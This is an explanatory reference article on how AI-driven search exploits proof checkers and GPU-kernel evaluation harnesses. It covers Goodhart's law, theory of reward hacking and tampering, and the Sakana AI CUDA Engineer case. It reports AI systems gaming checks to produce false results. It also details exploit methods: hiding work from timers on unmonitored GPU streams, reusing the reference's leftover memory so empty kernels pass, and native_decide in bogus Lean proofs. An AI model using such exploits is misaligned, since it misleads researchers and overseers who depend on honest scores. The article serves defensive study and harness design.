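# When AI search exploits proof checkers and evaluation harnesses

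## How a search is run against an automatic checker

Large language models can write programs and mathematical proofs faster than anyone can read them, so researchers often pair a model with a program that automatically checks whether each output is correct or scores how good it is. This method has produced new mathematical constructions, solutions to olympiad problems and faster code for graphics processors. It has also produced results that failed closer inspection because the model's output passed the test without doing the task.

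The *proposer* is the model, or the model together with the search loop that runs it, and each thing it produces is a *candidate*. The *checker* is the program that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. The *evaluation harness* is the code around the checker that runs candidates, times them, compares outputs and reports results. An *exploit* is a candidate that passes or scores well because of a fault in the checker or harness, without doing the task. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for scoring well in any way the task-setter did not intend, whether or not it relies on a software fault.

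### The loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early search loop that paired a language model with an automatic evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, using the problem of building a graph that joins 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a cycle of length four. The system keeps a population of programs that produce graphs. In each round it picks some of the better-scoring programs and passes them to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user usually supplies, runs each new program and scores its graph by counting the lines and subtracting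 a penalty for triangles and four-cycles. High-scoring programs become the parents of the next round.

An AlphaEvolve user writes a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple first program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months. A single run could last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Nobody reads all of them. The user sees the best score so far and the program that produced it, so the first sign of a mistake in the evaluation function may be a surprisingly good result.

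A search can use a checker's verdicts to revise candidates as well as to select among them. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) also fed the verdicts back to the model as text. Their tool returns the compiler's error message, a note that the outputs differ, or the measured speedup, and the model can then revise its code.

Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model. In *expert iteration*, they train a model on those of its own outputs that the checker accepted, let the improved model try again, and repeat. Google DeepMind's proof-writing system AlphaProof learns in a similar way. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had it try to prove or disprove some 80 million formal statements. Its own successful proofs and disproofs made up 90 per cent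 of each training batch, and human-written proofs made up the rest. Failed attempts were not used for training.

### Yes-or-no checkers and graded checkers

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that in machine learning for theorem proving, the reward is typically a binary signal based on whether a completed proof is valid. AlphaProof adds a penalty of one point per step to favour short proofs, but a search still succeeds only when the checker accepts the whole proof.

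Speed comes in degrees, and so does the reward for it. Tehrani and colleagues gave a program zero if it failed to compile or produced wrong output. If the output was right and the program ran *s* times as fast as the baseline, the reward was

σ(1 + *s* − 1.8), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A correct program that matches the baseline's speed (*s* = 1) scores about 0.55. One that runs three times as fast scores 0.90, and one that is measured at ten times as fast scores 0.9999, whether or not the speedup is real.

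Whether a checker gives a graded score or a yes-or-no verdict affects how a search finds and ranks exploits. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps. A fault in a graded harness can allow the same gradual improvement. For example, a program that hides a little of its work from the clock scores a little better, and its descendants can hide more. A yes-or-no checker gives no credit for an exploit that almost works. Grading also moves exploits to the top of the ranking, since a false tenfold speedup outranks every real twofold one, whereas a yes-or-no checker gives a false proof it accepts the same score as a valid one.

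### Testing a GPU kernel

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). In the usual task, the proposer receives a reference program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and must write a replacement that gives the same outputs in less time.

The test that Tehrani and colleagues ran is typical. The harness compiles the candidate, then runs it and the reference on the same inputs. Every number in the candidate's output must be within 0.001 of the corresponding number from the reference. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round fractions, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums. If the candidate passes, the harness does three warm-up runs and a hundred timed runs, and reports the median time. The speedup is the baseline's time divided by the candidate's. *KernelZero* (2026) also checks correctness before speed,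 and allows only one candidate at a time on each GPU because programs that share a GPU affect each other's timings.

Nearly every part of this procedure has to be trustworthy. The inputs have to be varied enough to expose a wrong program, the comparison has to use numbers the candidate actually computed, and the timing has to include all of the work. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different type of AI processor, states that a candidate earns credit for speed only when the evaluator can validate its output and attribute the measured time to its execution.

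Timing a candidate program accurately is hard because the candidate often runs in the same process as the clock. GPUs accept work through several queues, called streams. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a candidate that moves its computation to a stream the timer does not monitor. The timer then records little more than the time needed to launch the job, and the computation finishes before the harness compares outputs, so the answer is correct. To prevent this, the benchmark runs the timing and accuracy tests in separate processes, out of the candidate's reach.

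A GPU's maximum speed provides a check on reported timings that does not depend on the harness. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a popular set of GPU tasks, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The job takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so no program that does all of them can finish in under 0.138 milliseconds. A lower reported time proves that something is wrong. This check cannot catch a false speedup that stays within what the hardware could do.

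### Checking a Lean proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, that is, software in which people or models write proofs for a computer to verify. A proof passes through these stages:

1. **Source text.** The author writes the theorem's statement and a proof in a file.
2. **Tactics.** Most proofs consist of *tactics*, commands that build parts of the argument automatically. Where a part is missing, the author can write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean should report.
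3. **Proof term.** The tactics assemble a data structure that encodes the whole argument. For "if P and Q, then Q and P", it is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order.
4. **Proof kernel.** A small core program checks that the term really is a proof of the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic.
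5. **List of axioms.** A command prints every assumption on which the proof rests. Three standard axioms are harmless. An entry for `sorry` means that the proof, or something it relies on, is incomplete.
6. **External checker.** Optionally, Lean exports the proof to a file and a separately written program checks it again.

This design is meant to work even if tactics are unreliable. If an accidental bug makes a tactic build a bad term, the proof kernel rejects the term. Nobody has to trust the export program either, according to *Export format*, because the external checker shows the user the statements it has checked.

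Besides building terms, Lean code can manipulate Lean itself. Such code, called a *metaprogram*, can add a theorem without sending it to the proof kernel, or change how Lean interprets a statement. Both happen in the *front end*, the parts of Lean that read source text, run tactics and print messages. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, as a precaution in checking them rather than a claim about the model's intent.

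The guide recommends checking that Lean marks the proof as accepted and printing the axioms it uses when the proof's author is honest. A tool that replays the stored proofs through the proof kernel also catches some simple attacks. The guide recommends Comparator for defending against a determined attacker. Comparator checks a submitted proof against the theorem's statement, which the task-setter has written in a separate file. It builds the proof in a sandbox to protect the rest of the machine, then exports the result, confirms that the statement matches the original, rejects any axiom outside a permitted list and runs the proof through the proof kernel.

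According to its documentation, users of Lean's *Comparator* must still trust the statement file and everything it imports, the sandbox, the operating system and hardware beneath it, and the proof kernel. They must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, since its code could have tampered with the statement file. If they switch on nanoda, an independent checker, the guarantee holds as long as either nanoda or the proof kernel is correct. The public Lean Kernel Arena lists more than a dozen alternatives to the official proof kernel, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and TeX. Lean's developers value this variety because a disagreement between two implementations reveals a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

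AlphaProof's search discards any step that uses `sorry`. Every finished proof is then checked again with the standard Lean program and tested to confirm that it uses only the three standard axioms. The recheck relies on the official proof kernel, so a false proof that exploits a kernel bug would pass both times.

### Where the fault can lie

A search can exploit a *specification gap* in the task statement, which is a difference between what someone wanted and what they formally asked for. One earlier KernelBench task asked for the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/*n*. A program that returns this constant without reading its input is correct and very fast, and no improvement to the checker would reject it. Lean tasks have the same weakness. Suppose a task-setter wants to know whether a conjecture C is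 true, and asks for a value X, meant to be "true" or "false", with a proof that C holds exactly when X does. A prover can choose C itself as X, which makes the proof trivial and leaves the question unanswered. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found faulty statements in all five Lean benchmarks they audited.

KernelBench's developers also saw GPU kernels that did nothing and still passed. The harness had run the reference program first, which left the right answer in a region of memory, and then read the candidate's output from that same region. The fault was in the harness, which compared the reference's answer with itself; the task and the rule for comparing outputs were sound. A Lean harness can fail in a similar way if it relies on the front end's report that a proof succeeded. A bug in the tactic `apply?` made that report unreliable in Lean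 versions before 4.20.0.

A *soundness bug* is a fault in a proof checker's core, or kernel, that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A single one is enough to prove anything. For example, if a kernel mishandled very large numbers and accepted *n* = *n* + 1 for one of them, subtracting *n* from both sides would give 0 = 1, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic adds the compiler to the core that the user must trust, because it runs compiled code and admits the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this tactic in a bogus proof of the theorem. The proof's list of axioms shows an extra entry from `native_decide` after the standard three. External checkers can't verify such proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

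Faults in the statement (specification gaps) need a different repair from faults in the harness or the checker's core. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of GPU tasks from NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) removed tasks whose ambiguous definitions let their AI agent get a high speedup. They also added defences against exploits of the harness, such as running each candidate in a separate process. This reference covers faults in the harness and the checker's core, and includes specification gaps only where a case involves both kinds of fault.

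### How an exploit arises

Some exploits begin as accidents. A model that writes thousands of variants will write some malformed ones, and occasionally a malformed program scores well. Bäuerle and colleagues report AlphaEvolve candidates that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data. The search then includes the high scorer in later prompts as an example to improve on, so an exploit can persist even if the model did not intend it.

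If a checker accepts a false proof and the model is then trained on accepted proofs, it becomes more likely to write similar false proofs, including on new problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their example is the `apply?` bug, but a single bug is weak evidence for a claim about every loophole.

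A model that knows how its work is scored may also exploit a checker deliberately. It might have read the harness's code or inferred the rules from feedback. Tehrani and colleagues built a tool that reports each detected hack to the model, along with the reason it was flagged. This helps a model that is trying to comply, but it could equally help one that is trying to avoid detection.

The finished code seldom shows whether an exploit was accidental, a habit learned in training, or deliberate, because all three can produce the same empty GPU kernel. The code's history is more informative. An accident should appear once and then spread to programs derived from it, while a trained habit should become more frequent with each version of the model. The best evidence of a deliberate exploit is usually the model's written reasoning, if it discusses the grader before the code appears.

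## The argument that a strong search will find any hole

Long before language models could write a proof or a GPU kernel, researchers expected searches to exploit their checkers. A checker measures only approximately what its user wants, so some bad candidates score well. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find one of these, and because it ranks candidates by score alone, it won't reject a bad candidate in favor of a good one unless the good one scores higher. In its strongest form, the argument concludes that a powerful enough search will find any hole in its checker.

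### Goodhart's law

The idea is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and the timing of GPU kernels can illustrate all four.

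In the *regressional* variant, the measurement equals the true quality plus random noise, so picking the highest measurement selects for luck as well as quality. Timings vary from run to run, so the fastest-looking of ten thousand GPU kernels is probably a little slower than its recorded time, even if nothing has gone wrong. Every inexact measure has this problem, though timing the winner again removes most of the effect.

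The *extremal* variant occurs when a search leaves the range in which the measure was reliable. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among GPU kernels that people write by hand, a shorter measured time nearly always means a faster program, but if a kernel appears to run a hundred times faster than the manufacturer's own library, the measurement is probably broken. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from coding, in which an instruction to maximize test coverage leads to tests that run every line of a program without testing its logic.

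*Causal* failures can come from acting on the measure directly. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the average without teaching them anything, and a candidate that slows the harness's clock raises its measured speedup without running any faster. In the *adversarial* variant, a second party with its own goals responds to the measure. The standard illustration, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that its results probably do not capture adversarial effects, because its models were too weak to produce them, and that its scaling laws might break down once models become capable enough.

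Manheim and Garrabrant hold that all these effects matter more as optimization gets stronger, but their models do not show how quickly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the distribution has a long tail, so that very large errors are not too rare, pushing the measure higher is more likely to make the real outcome worse. Exploits produce errors of that size. Noise may shift a timing by a few per cent, whereas a program that skips the work can show almost any speedup.

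### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the informal worry into a definition. They compare *policies*, which are rules, possibly random ones, for choosing what to do. A language model with fixed weights is a policy for writing outputs. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true goal. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

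J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the real result. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, though it does half as much good. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch raises the score while lowering the real result.

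Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies can vary continuously, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same reward. To see why in the simplest case, suppose neither reward is constant and the same policies are best and worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π scores the same as some mixture under the first reward, at λ = α, and some mixture under the second, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, then α = β for every policy, so the two rankings agree.

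With a yes-or-no checker, a model that submits a working exploit 60 per cent of the time has a higher acceptance rate than one that solves the task honestly half the time. Even a single exploit therefore makes the checker hackable once the model can learn to produce it often enough.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.) But training adjusts a model's probabilities continuously, so the pessimistic theorem applies.

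The theorem shows only that a misleading pair of policies exists, not that any search would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they thought that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy does worse on the true goal than a baseline policy. By that definition, an exploit on a problem the model could never have solved may not count, because no honest success was lost, even though the exploit would put a false result on the record.

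### Tampering with the reward

A candidate may also interfere with its own scoring. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when a reward-maximizing agent would gain by doing this. They say the agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause it and the event would increase the reward the agent observes.

In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. A second version leaves the rewards alone but lets the agent stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens.

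Both kinds of interference have counterparts in an evaluation harness. Editing a time limit changes the reward function itself. Moving work to a GPU stream that the timer does not monitor gives the reward function a false input. Returning the constant 1/*n* for the mean of a softmax does neither. Everitt and colleagues would call it gaming a badly specified reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

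Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and expected the problem to become more common as agents improved. They also doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents that have no incentive to tamper, for example by having an agent judge its plans with the reward function it has at the time of planning. They state that the causal diagrams behind these conclusions can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot establish one. Even where an ideal reward-maximizer would have such an incentive, a trained network may not act on it, because it need not pursue reward at all.

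### What evolutionary search did to its tests

Much of the early evidence came from evolutionary algorithms, which copy, mutate and select programs or simulated creatures according to a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. Several concern GenProg, a tool that repairs buggy programs by mutating them and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. GenProg is a close precursor of the loops that now use language models.

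GenProg was given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output was in order. It exploited this specification gap by making the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another experiment stored the correct outputs in text files and rewarded programs for producing similar output. One variant deleted the files, and the harness, with nothing to compare against, gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. In a third project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

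Evolutionary search also exploited faults in simulators. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier deck. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and scored the landing as very gentle. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert* that triggered a previously unknown bug and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

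None of these searches had any representation of a grader, so the stories are good evidence that an exploit does not require intent. They are much weaker evidence of how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can't be used to calculate a rate. Selecting striking anecdotes can make exploits seem more common than they are, but many exploits also go unreported because researchers usually fix such faults and publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are.

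Even a study that reports a denominator may count something other than exploits. GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs. They counted any patch that made the program pass its tests as a repair, so the figure does not separate real repairs from exploits.

### The prediction in numbers

A simple model makes it possible to test the argument with count data. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt produces a valid solution, and *e* the probability that it produces an exploit. Assume that attempts are independent and that the checker accepts all valid solutions and all exploits but nothing else.

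With a yes-or-no checker, the expected exploit share of accepted outputs is

*e* / (*p* + *e*).

On average, ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many exploits and ten times as many valid solutions, so the ratio between them does not depend on the number of attempts.

A graded checker that keeps only the best score behaves differently. If an exploit outscores all honest work, one is enough to win, and the probability of finding at least one in *N* attempts is

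1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

If *e* = 0.0001, or one exploit in ten thousand attempts, exploits make up about 0.03 per cent of accepted outputs on an easy task with *p* = 0.3 and about 91 per cent on a hard task with *p* = 0.00001. The share rises because valid solutions have become rarer than exploits, not because the checker is worse or the model produces exploits more often. If the task is impossible, as when a prover receives a false theorem, *p* is zero and every accepted output is an exploit.

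The table gives the probability that a search returns an exploit. The search stops at the first accepted output if the checker is yes-or-no, and keeps the highest-scoring output if the checker is graded.

| Attempts allowed | Easy task, yes-or-no | Hard task, yes-or-no | Either task, graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
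| 8,192 | 0.03% | 54% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 91% | over 99.9% |

After 8,192 attempts, a graded search ends with an exploit about 56 per cent of the time, even on a task that the model can solve honestly in nearly one in three attempts. The yes-or-no search gives similar results on the hard task, but for a different reason. It often finds nothing for thousands of attempts, and when it does find something, it is usually an exploit.

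Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, also find that if some accepted outputs are wrong, more sampling cannot push accuracy among accepted outputs above a fixed limit. They let models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then judged that program with a longer set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, which surprised them at first because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. The share rose because a few attempts were enough for the easy tasks, and the hard tasks that remained were more prone to false passes. The limit applies whatever causes a false pass, and most of those they inspected were ordinary logic errors or missed edge cases, not attempts to cheat.

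Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as free of such errors, which amounts to setting *e* to zero. Faults in Lean's front end or proof kernel would make *e* small but not zero. A small *e* may not be enough, because the share of valid results depends on the ratio of *e* to *p*. If a checker is a thousand times harder to fool but the problems are a thousand times harder to solve, the share is no better.

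### Training on accepted outputs

In expert iteration, accepted outputs become training data, including any exploits. Suppose a developer has 50 of the easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones, allows 8,192 attempts at each with a yes-or-no checker, and keeps the first accepted output for each task. Every easy task produces an accepted output, which is almost always valid. About 30 of the hard tasks produce one, and about 27 of those outputs are exploits. Exploits therefore make up roughly 34 per cent of the training data.

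If the developer instead keeps every accepted output, the easy tasks supply about 123,000, and the share of exploits falls below 0.1 per cent. Limiting the number of outputs kept per task prevents easy tasks from dominating the data, but it also gives the hard tasks, and their exploits, far more weight.

Suppose that training on one output per task makes exploits ten times as likely on every task, and valid solutions to the hard tasks ten times as likely too. The exploit share on each hard task stays at 91 per cent, but the pooled share rises from 34 to about 46 per cent because nearly all the hard tasks now produce an accepted output. Training raises the pooled share only if the model's ability to find valid solutions doesn't grow fast enough. If valid solutions to the hard tasks had become a thousand times as likely instead of ten, the pooled share would have dropped to about 5 per cent.

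Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for a related method, reinforcement learning from a checker's verdicts. They pool all accepted outputs, which weights each task by how often its outputs pass. Write *A* for the overall acceptance probability, *q* for the exploit share of accepted outputs and *z* for the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to valid solutions. In an idealized, continuous version of training,

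d*z*/d*t* = *A*(1 − *A*) [ (*s*ₑ − *s*ᵥ) · (*s*ᵥ − *s*ᵣ) + *q* ‖*s*ₑ − *s*ᵥ‖² ].

Here *s*ₑ, *s*ᵥ and *s*ᵣ are the directions of parameter change that most quickly raise the probability of exploits, valid solutions and rejected outputs respectively. The term with *q* is never negative, because exploits earn reward in proportion to their share, so a larger share strengthens the push towards more of them. The dot product is positive if the changes that favour valid outputs over rejected ones favour exploits even more, and negative if learning to do the task moves the model away from exploits. When exploits are rare, *q* is tiny, so the dot product largely decides the outcome.

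Their simulations support this. With a starting share of 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout training; with 30 per cent, it rose and then fell; with 10 per cent, it improved. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits and prompts that contained a wrong answer with the right ending. Acceptance reached 99.4 per cent and correctness fell to 2.2 per cent. This shows how large the effect can be, but they had first taught the model to produce exploits as often as correct answers, which is very different from a search that begins with one exploit in ten thousand attempts.

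### What the prediction assumes

If *e* is zero, the model cannot produce an exploit, and no amount of search will help. If *e* is one in ten thousand, a graded search needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of finding an exploit, and if it is one in a billion, about 700 million. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found exploits of faulty checkers within four queries in every trial, but it searched a fixed pool that already contained them. For a real checker, nobody knows *e* in advance, and it may change with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks, while Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes make up a smaller share of stronger models' accepted programs. Both findings can be true if *p* grows faster than *e*.

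The argument also holds only if attempts are independent. Suppose the average *e* is still one in ten thousand, but only because one task in ten has an exploit that turns up once in a thousand attempts and the other nine have none. After 8,192 attempts, exploits win on about 10 per cent of tasks instead of 56 per cent. Evolutionary loops also violate independence, but they make exploits more common, because the descendants of a successful exploit inherit it. The GenProg variant that deleted the target files even changed the scores of programs that contained no exploit.

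Finally, the argument assumes that nobody repairs the checker during the search. In practice people do, with mixed success. One account in Lehman and colleagues' collection describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the search then broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In other projects, including the GenProg ones, repairs eventually worked. But someone must first notice the fault, which requires a separate check on correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that outputs and verdicts alone cannot reveal whether accepted answers are wrong.

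Subject to those assumptions, the argument makes four predictions that records of real searches can test:

1. **Harder tasks.** The exploit share of accepted outputs should rise as valid solutions become rarer, and reach 100 per cent on impossible tasks.
2. **More search.** With a graded checker, the best result should more often be an exploit as attempts increase. With a yes-or-no checker, the share on any single task should stay the same, but the share across all solved tasks should rise as longer searches add results from the harder ones.
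3. **Graded scores.** Where valid solutions are common, exploits should take a larger share of top-scoring results than of the outputs that a yes-or-no checker accepts.
4. **Training against the checker.** Exploits should become more frequent from one version of a model to the next, unless training improves honest performance faster.

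## The AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups

In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Within days, outside users showed that at least one of the fastest kernels was not doing its task, and the company apologized.

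### The claim and the apology

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search over KernelBench's 250 tasks. Language models first translate each task's PyTorch reference into a working CUDA program. In each later round, the system samples four new programs from a mixture of four models, checks their outputs against the reference and times the ones that pass. The next prompt includes up to five earlier programs that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the models can infer what made the later ones faster. The models' weights never change. Each optimized GPU kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

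The search matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those 186 and 1.34× on all 250. The larger speedups came from a few tasks, and a few absurd timings can produce all the headline figures while barely changing the median. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) lists a speedup of 57× for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, but only 1.24× for EfficientNetB2, a complete image-recognition network.

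Sakana published its programs, and people who ran them found that one listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who called the original code subtly wrong and noted that two benchmark runs had given wildly different results.

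In a statement on X, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana then credited the user @main_horse with discovering that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana said the system could also exploit some of the benchmark's tasks, apologized, and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report, Ha put the real gains closer to 10 to 100 per cent. That would make the programs 1.1 to 2 times as fast as the baseline.

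Lange and colleagues write in their amended report that the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". They don't give the percentage or say whether a case is an attempt, an accepted program or a task, so readers can't calculate an exploit rate from the report.

Sakana had seen a similar fault before the launch. Halfacree wrote in the original article, before the apology, that the company had discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. According to the report, its developers also tested the top programs on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. Testing on more inputs does not guard against the reuse of earlier output.

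### How leftover memory passed for an answer

PyTorch allocates memory for a GPU program's output, reusing blocks that earlier computations have finished with. The function `torch::empty` allocates a block without erasing its old contents. Using it is not suspicious, because erasing takes time and a correct program overwrites the whole block anyway. One matrix-multiplication program in Sakana AI's public archive allocates its output with `torch::empty`.

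The fault arises from the order of events:

1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the correct output into a block of memory.
2. That block goes back to the pool with its contents intact. The harness still has the correct values elsewhere, for example in a copy that it keeps for the comparison.
3. The harness runs the candidate on the same inputs. The candidate asks for a block of the same size and receives the one that the reference has just released.
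4. The candidate writes little or nothing into it.
5. The harness reads the block, finds the correct output there, and passes the candidate.

Suppose the task is to double the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reference leaves its answers, 2, 4, 6 and 8, in memory. A candidate with an indexing mistake computes only the first answer and writes it over the reference's 2. The other three answers are still the reference's, so the candidate passes.

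New random inputs don't expose the exploit, because the reference computes the correct answer for each one just before the candidate runs. A tighter tolerance doesn't either, because the values left over from the reference match exactly. An exact match on a complicated calculation is a warning sign, since separate implementations usually have small rounding differences.

An outside test exposed the fault by running the two programs in both orders. The candidate passed only when the reference ran first. With the order reversed, its block of memory holds whatever another computation left behind. In the doubling example that might be four zeros, and the candidate would return 2, 0, 0 and 0. A program that computes the whole answer itself passes in either order. The test could still miss an exploit if an earlier trial of the same problem had left the answer in the pool, so it is safer to fill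 the free memory with junk values before the candidate starts.

### The speedup of a program that does nothing

Even an empty GPU program takes a few microseconds to launch. If the launch takes 0.005 milliseconds, an assumption made here for illustration, the speedup it earns is the reference's running time divided by 0.005. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published running times on an Nvidia H100 for several KernelBench tasks, before and after it enlarged them for version 0.1. They give these results:

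| Task | Original reference time | Speedup for doing nothing | Reference time in v0.1 | Speedup for doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU (sets negative numbers to zero) | 0.013 ms | 2.6 | 6.97 ms | 1,394 |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 21 | 8.47 ms | 1,694 |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 69 | 3.81 ms | 762 |

All six speedups come from the same empty program. The lab had good reason to enlarge the tasks, because launch time on the smallest ones hid any real difference between good and poor programs. But on some tasks the change also makes the empty program's false speedup hundreds of times larger, so it is safe only if the memory fault is gone.

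A program that computes only some of the outputs can also look very fast. Suppose a complete version would take three times as long as PyTorch, and that running time is proportional to the number of outputs computed. If the program computes one output in 450 and leaves the rest to the reference, it will appear 150 times faster than PyTorch.

The hardware limit described earlier can be used to detect extreme cases, such as a time of 0.005 milliseconds for the 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication, which would be 28 times faster than an H100 can do the arithmetic. But a program that skips half the work of a slow reference implementation could stay well within the limit.

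### The same fault elsewhere

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found what was probably the same fault a week before Sakana's launch. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a search with up to 300 attempts per problem on a modified KernelBench of about 220 tasks. The researchers inspected the solutions by hand and removed one that was "way too fast". They believed its output had landed in memory that the correct reference solution had used. The highest speedup they kept was 30x. They noticed the faulty solution because of its speed, so they may have missed milder cases in which a candidate skips some of its work and gains a believable speedup.

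In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found the fault in KernelBench's own harness. They trained Kevin, a model that writes CUDA programs, by reinforcement learning with rewards from KernelBench tasks. The fault would let a program pass even if it computed only part of the output correctly. They fixed this by running the candidate before the reference, which makes the outside users' test a permanent part of the harness. They also enlarged tasks whose running time was mostly launch time, and ran each candidate in a sandbox so that an illegal memory access would not crash the training.

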